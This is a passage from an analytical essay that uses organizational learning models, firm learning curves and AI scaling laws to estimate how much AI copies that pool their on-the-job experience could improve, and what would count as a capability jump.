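When members conform quickly, moderate staff turnover improves the code. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some are right where the code is wrong. Turnover helps even more if reality changes. March ran the model with a 2% chance that each fact would flip in any period. Without turnover, the organization learned for a while but eventually did no better than guessing, because once everyone agreed, nobody could correct the code. With a 10% chance of each member leaving per period, it maintained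 a moderate level of knowledge.

AI copies could have this problem more severely. Copies of one model start with the same beliefs, unlike the members of March's simulated organization, so they differ only through experience. Merging them every night would erase much of that variety, and a developer that never loses a copy wouldn't get newcomers to add more.

The analogy has a large gap, however, because AI copies can observe results for themselves. If a shared belief makes programs crash, each copy will soon find out, whatever the others believe. March's finding is a better guide to work whose results come late. Suppose a few AI consultants discover an approach that helps clients more than the usual one, but only after two years. Even if each nightly merge had a 1% chance of erasing the new approach, the approach would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving the two years. How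 fast the copies can safely pool what they learn therefore depends on how long it takes to tell good lessons from bad ones.

### Keeping some copies apart

One remedy is to let small groups learn separately and exchange only some of what they find. *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (Fang, Lee and Schilling, 2006) changed March's model so that members learned directly from better-performing contacts instead of from a code. It also made the problem harder by dividing reality's 100 facts into sets of five and counting a set only if a member got all five right.

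A random belief is right one time in three, so a member starts with all five beliefs in a given set right only one time in 243. The few who do can easily lose that combination if they adopt the majority view of contacts who are doing better on other sets. Small groups give a good combination time to spread locally before the majority view of the whole organization can displace it.

Performance was highest when about 10% of the links ran between groups. With more links between groups, members learned faster at first but ended up with worse beliefs. Both extremes did badly, with an average score of only about 37 out of 100 when every member had a link to every other and close to zero when the groups were completely isolated. Fang, Lee and Schilling's 2010 version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, also argues for semi-isolated groups. The 10% figure is specific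 to this simulation and doesn't indicate how much AI copies should share.

An AI developer could merge copies often within groups and pass only a few lessons between groups. Client confidentiality already separates copies into groups like this, though often too completely. The groups' weights would diverge, making them harder to merge later, so notes or distillation might be better for sharing lessons between groups.

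The developer has other sources of variety that firms lack. It can store old versions of a model and restore one if the current consensus turns out to be wrong. It can also have copies experiment on purpose. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, found that experimentation helped a great deal if it was not excessive, and that a little turnover reduced the harm from fast conformity.

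March also found that, for any average speed of conforming, a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group that all learned at the same speed. The slow learners supplied most of the useful variety but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so an employee has no reason to volunteer to be slow. A developer can assign some copies to update rarely. But the customers who get those copies will temporarily have a worse product, and a rival that gives every copy the latest lessons will look better until people find the mistakes in those lessons.

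## What forecast the comparison gives, and whether firms are the right comparison

Studies of firms give rough values for how steep learning curves are, how long knowledge lasts and how well it transfers. Together, these values give a forecast for AI copies that pool what they learn. The forecast is only an illustration, because none of the values comes from such systems and some are little better than guesses.

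### A worked estimate

Suppose 1,000 AI copies and one firm start with no experience, and each copy does as much work in a month as the firm does. After five years, each copy has done 60 months of work. The firm learns alone and keeps 75% of its knowledge each month, the rate from the first study of forgetting at the Liberty shipyards, so its knowledge stock levels off at the equivalent of four months of work.

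If the copies keep everything they learn and share it fully, each can draw on 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 months of work, which is 15,000 times the firm's stock. An 80% curve has a learning exponent of 0.322, and 15,000^0.322 is about 22, so the firm's unit cost is about 22 times the copies'.

If lessons transfer imperfectly, each copy has its own 60 months of experience plus θ times the other copies' 59,940. When θ is 0.1, the total is 6,054 months. In the least favorable case below, the copies also forget as fast as the firm does, so each has four months of its own experience plus 1% of the others' 3,996.

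| Assumptions about the copies | Effective experience, in months | Learning exponent | Firm's cost divided by the copies' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, share fully | 60,000 | 0.322 | 22 |
| Keep everything, θ = 0.1 | 6,054 | 0.322 | 11 |
| The same, but experience explains half the exponent | 6,054 | 0.161 | 3 |
| Forget like the firm, θ = 0.01, half the exponent | 44 | 0.161 | 1.5 |

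The learning exponent matters most. Starting from the first row, giving the copies the firm's rate of loss reduces the advantage from 22-fold to 9-fold, lowering θ to 0.01 reduces it to about 5.2-fold, and halving the exponent reduces it to 4.7-fold. The exponent is also very uncertain, and the first row's advantage would be 141-fold on a 70% curve but 2-fold on a 95% curve.

Halving the exponent is a rough allowance for other causes of improvement. It is based on Lafond and colleagues' finding that experience and time contributed about equally to the wartime fall in costs, though that finding doesn't describe the exponent itself. With their exponent of 0.055, estimated from total unit costs, even perfect copies would have only a 1.7-fold advantage.

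Comparing the copies with a firm that forgets also makes their advantage look larger. Thompson's archival records suggest that the shipyards may have forgotten nothing, and the 22-fold advantage shrinks to 9-fold against a firm with perfect retention. Most of the advantage comes in the first year, after which the copies are already 13-fold ahead. Over the next four years, their costs fall by only about 12% a year.

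### Cheaper work and new work

Lafond and colleagues note that wartime factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing, for instance, froze the B-17's basic design after building only 134 of an eventual 6,981. A plant could cut the cost of a bomber to 1/22 of the original and still be building the same bomber. Lafond and colleagues warn that this reliance on fixed designs limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs, as AI models do.

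Lower costs can still lead to new abilities if errors fall along with them, as defects did at the car plant. When one mistake can ruin a job with many steps, a system that makes 22 times fewer mistakes per step can finish jobs about 22 times as long with the same chance of success. But this helps only with long jobs made of steps the system can already do, not with inventing steps that no copy has tried.

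Cost curves can also miss progress. Lafond and colleagues cite Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew, who found that unit costs in research-intensive sectors of Indian industry tended to rise with experience, possibly because the research went into better products. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved substantially before anyone produced them commercially. A firm's learning curve is therefore weak evidence for or against new abilities.

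### Scaling laws

AI models have learning curves of their own, called scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of data it trains on. Novikov remarks that an engineer planning the next large language model is using Wright's curve with tokens in place of aircraft. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and others, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

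L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted it badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit raised β from 0.28 to 0.37. With either value, doubling the data removes about a fifth of the error that more data could remove, which is close to an 80% curve.

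The total error falls much less. For a model with 70 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of data, the corrected formula gives an error of 2.10. A thousand times as much data would lower it only to 1.91, because E alone is 1.82.

Yet small declines in this error have come with new abilities, which is the main advantage of scaling laws over firms as a comparison. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who recalls that each increase in scale used to bring "bundles of capabilities" but says developers now have to work to unlock each capability.

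Learning on the job is more like practice than like reading text, and the kind of experience matters a lot when learning from practice. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use tools on tasks such as programming and operating apps. They separately varied the number of attempts per task, the number of different tasks and the variety of environments, such as separate code repositories or apps. More attempts at the same tasks helped least, and more varied environments helped most. The researchers kept the amount of practice nearly constant when they varied tasks or environments, so those gains came from variety.

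The table extends these curves to a thousandfold increase and leaves out any error that experience can't remove:

| What grows a thousandfold | Exponent | Share of removable error or cost left |
|---|---|---|
| A factory's output, on an 80% curve | 0.32 | 11% |
| A language model's training text | 0.37 | 8% |
| An agent's attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 47% |
| Different tasks | 0.26 | 17% |
| Different worlds | 0.44 | 5% |

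The last three rows go far beyond the data, since the main experiments covered only a 32-fold range. He et al. also claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their exact values.

Still, this is a good reason to think that the comparison with firms understates what pooling could do. A factory mostly repeats similar work in one place, while a thousand copies of a model, each with a different client, would encounter far more variety. Some of the tests put the models in worlds they had not trained on, so familiarity does not fully explain the benefit. To get the same benefit, a developer would need access to the clients' sessions, which many clients refuse.

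Much steeper curves may not measure the same thing. *FLEX* (2025) reports that a system's training accuracy rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as its library of lessons grew from 1,001 items to 1,904. Taken as a learning curve, this implies a progress ratio of about 28%. But training accuracy measures success on the problems the system is learning from, so it is a poor guide to how well the system will do on new ones.

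Some kinds of practice may have no reliable curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. Agents trained with ten times as much computation typically scored higher on about four in five game levels. The overall trend was predictable, but in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with computation. Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

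Extrapolation is risky even where the curves are smooth. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula fits all the original data well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models widens. The worked estimate above extrapolates across nearly 14 doublings of experience.

### Industries and generations

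Industry-wide cost curves include the effects of new designs, new companies and inventions from elsewhere, which a single plant's curve leaves out, so they are a better match for an AI developer that regularly replaces its models. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the cost of each of 53 technologies as falling at its own steady average rate, with random shocks. They tested the method on past data to see how large forecast errors become over time. A forecaster using this approach would expect AI's earlier trend to continue and would treat a jump as an unusually large forecast error.

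Unlike a forecast based on experience, such a forecast gives no special role to the number of copies. The two kinds of forecast have rarely differed, because cumulative production has usually grown smoothly, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out. A sudden deployment of a million AI copies would break that pattern and could make them diverge, so the past record is least informative about the case where the forecast matters most.

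The growth of human knowledge across generations is the comparison that best supports a forecast of a jump in ability. People can now do many things that nobody could do at any price a thousand years ago. Human brains have probably changed little in that time, so the difference comes mostly from what people have learned, recorded and taught one another. Each human generation also has to learn from the beginning, and AI copies could skip much of that slow process.

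However, this comparison gives no usable rate. Population, wealth and tools grew along with knowledge, and there is no comparison group of humans who learned without pooling. Many of the gains also took centuries, partly because experiments, construction and persuasion take time. More recently, patents per researcher fell as research expanded, which suggests that adding learners brings diminishing returns here too. Human history therefore makes it plausible that pooled learning creates new abilities, but it doesn't show that this would happen quickly.

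### Deployment or the laboratory

Reed argues that AI needs deployment to become broadly superhuman, because it gets good at what it can practice. Programming is an exception, since the code is a large part of the work. For most other jobs, developers have descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that a more efficient learner would not help if the relevant data don't exist.

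He also doubts that laboratories can simulate what is missing. Researchers working away from the real task can't tell whether a higher test score means better work. He says, for example, that human maintainers would reject almost half the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a choice.

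Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues the opposite. It predicts that AI will first automate AI research and then invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. After that, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would supply over 300 years of experience per occupation. The essay tentatively predicts that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of this burst of research.

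Reed objects that nobody can develop such a learning method without varied real problems to test it on. Forethought replies that trained models transfer poorly between tasks but learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, and human learning evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. Developers could test a new method on very different digital tasks before trying it on real jobs.

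The evidence so far supports parts of both arguments. He and colleagues found that synthetic environments could outnumber real ones by about nine to one before performance began to collapse, but that synthetic attempts at tasks could outnumber real ones by only 1.4 to one. So simulation can add a lot to real experience, at least for small models, but it can't replace it.

Newer models also learn faster within a single task. *EdgeBench* found that, on 18 tasks where models began with similar scores, the amount they improved in two hours grew roughly eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. This favors the laboratory argument, since the models improved mainly between releases. But the tasks ran on computers and gave plentiful feedback, conditions in which Reed would expect AI to do well. Developers may also have used customers' sessions to train the newer models.

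Deployment moves a learner along its learning curve, while research can make the curve steeper or start it at a lower cost. The exponent had the largest effect in the worked estimate, so if research can raise it, research would help more than extra copies. Forethought's plan also needs far less experience than the 5,000 years that the 1,000 copies accumulate, so if the plan worked, the jump would come from a better learner rather than from the size of the pool.

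Both sides still need real workplaces to provide data. Forethought acknowledges that companies may refuse, and suggests that AI developers could offer them shares or train a private model for each one. Private models would protect a company's secrets but prevent pooling across companies.

### What would count as a jump

A steep rise in test scores can come from steady learning. *EdgeBench* found that agents' average scores over a long run follow

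S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S(t) is the score after time t, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If β is 1, doubling the time takes an agent from 10% of the ceiling to 18%, from 33% to 50%, or from 90% to 95%. The middle of the curve looks like a breakthrough even though nothing about the learner has changed.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) objects that this formula gives no reference for judging when learning has leveled off. It proposes comparing agents with repeated independent attempts. The best of ten such attempts beats an eleventh ten times out of eleven, which equals a lead of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. An agent that gains more than 400 points from ten times as much computation is therefore doing better than it would by making ten independent attempts and keeping the best.

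A criterion for a capability jump should also allow for the progress AI was already making. Suppose AI's error rate on unfamiliar jobs has been halving every year. A reasonable criterion would then require errors to fall to a quarter of their previous level each year for at least two years, and the system to complete some jobs that earlier versions could not do however much was spent on running them. These thresholds are arbitrary, so forecasters should choose them before the results arrive. To attribute the jump to pooled learning, they would also need to show that a version of the model without the pooled experience stayed on the old trend.

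If ordinary research continues to halve errors every year, pooled learning has to provide the second halving. On an 80% curve, that requires total experience to grow 8.6-fold each year. In the earlier example, where the model's training is worth 100 years of experience, 1,000 copies achieve this in their first year, cutting errors by a factor of 2.2. In their second year, they cut errors by only 19%.

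To keep up the pace, the developer would need about 8,400 copies in the second year, 72,000 in the third and 620,000 in the fourth. If the exponent were half as large, each halving would take 74 times as much experience, so the developer would need about 7,300 copies in the first year and 3 billion in the fourth. Faster copies could replace some of these, but only in work that doesn't have to wait for people or events.

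A faster earlier trend is harder to beat. The learning speed that *EdgeBench* measured doubled about every three months, which is a 16-fold increase in a year. On an 80% curve, improving 16-fold every year through experience alone would require experience to grow about 5,500-fold each year.
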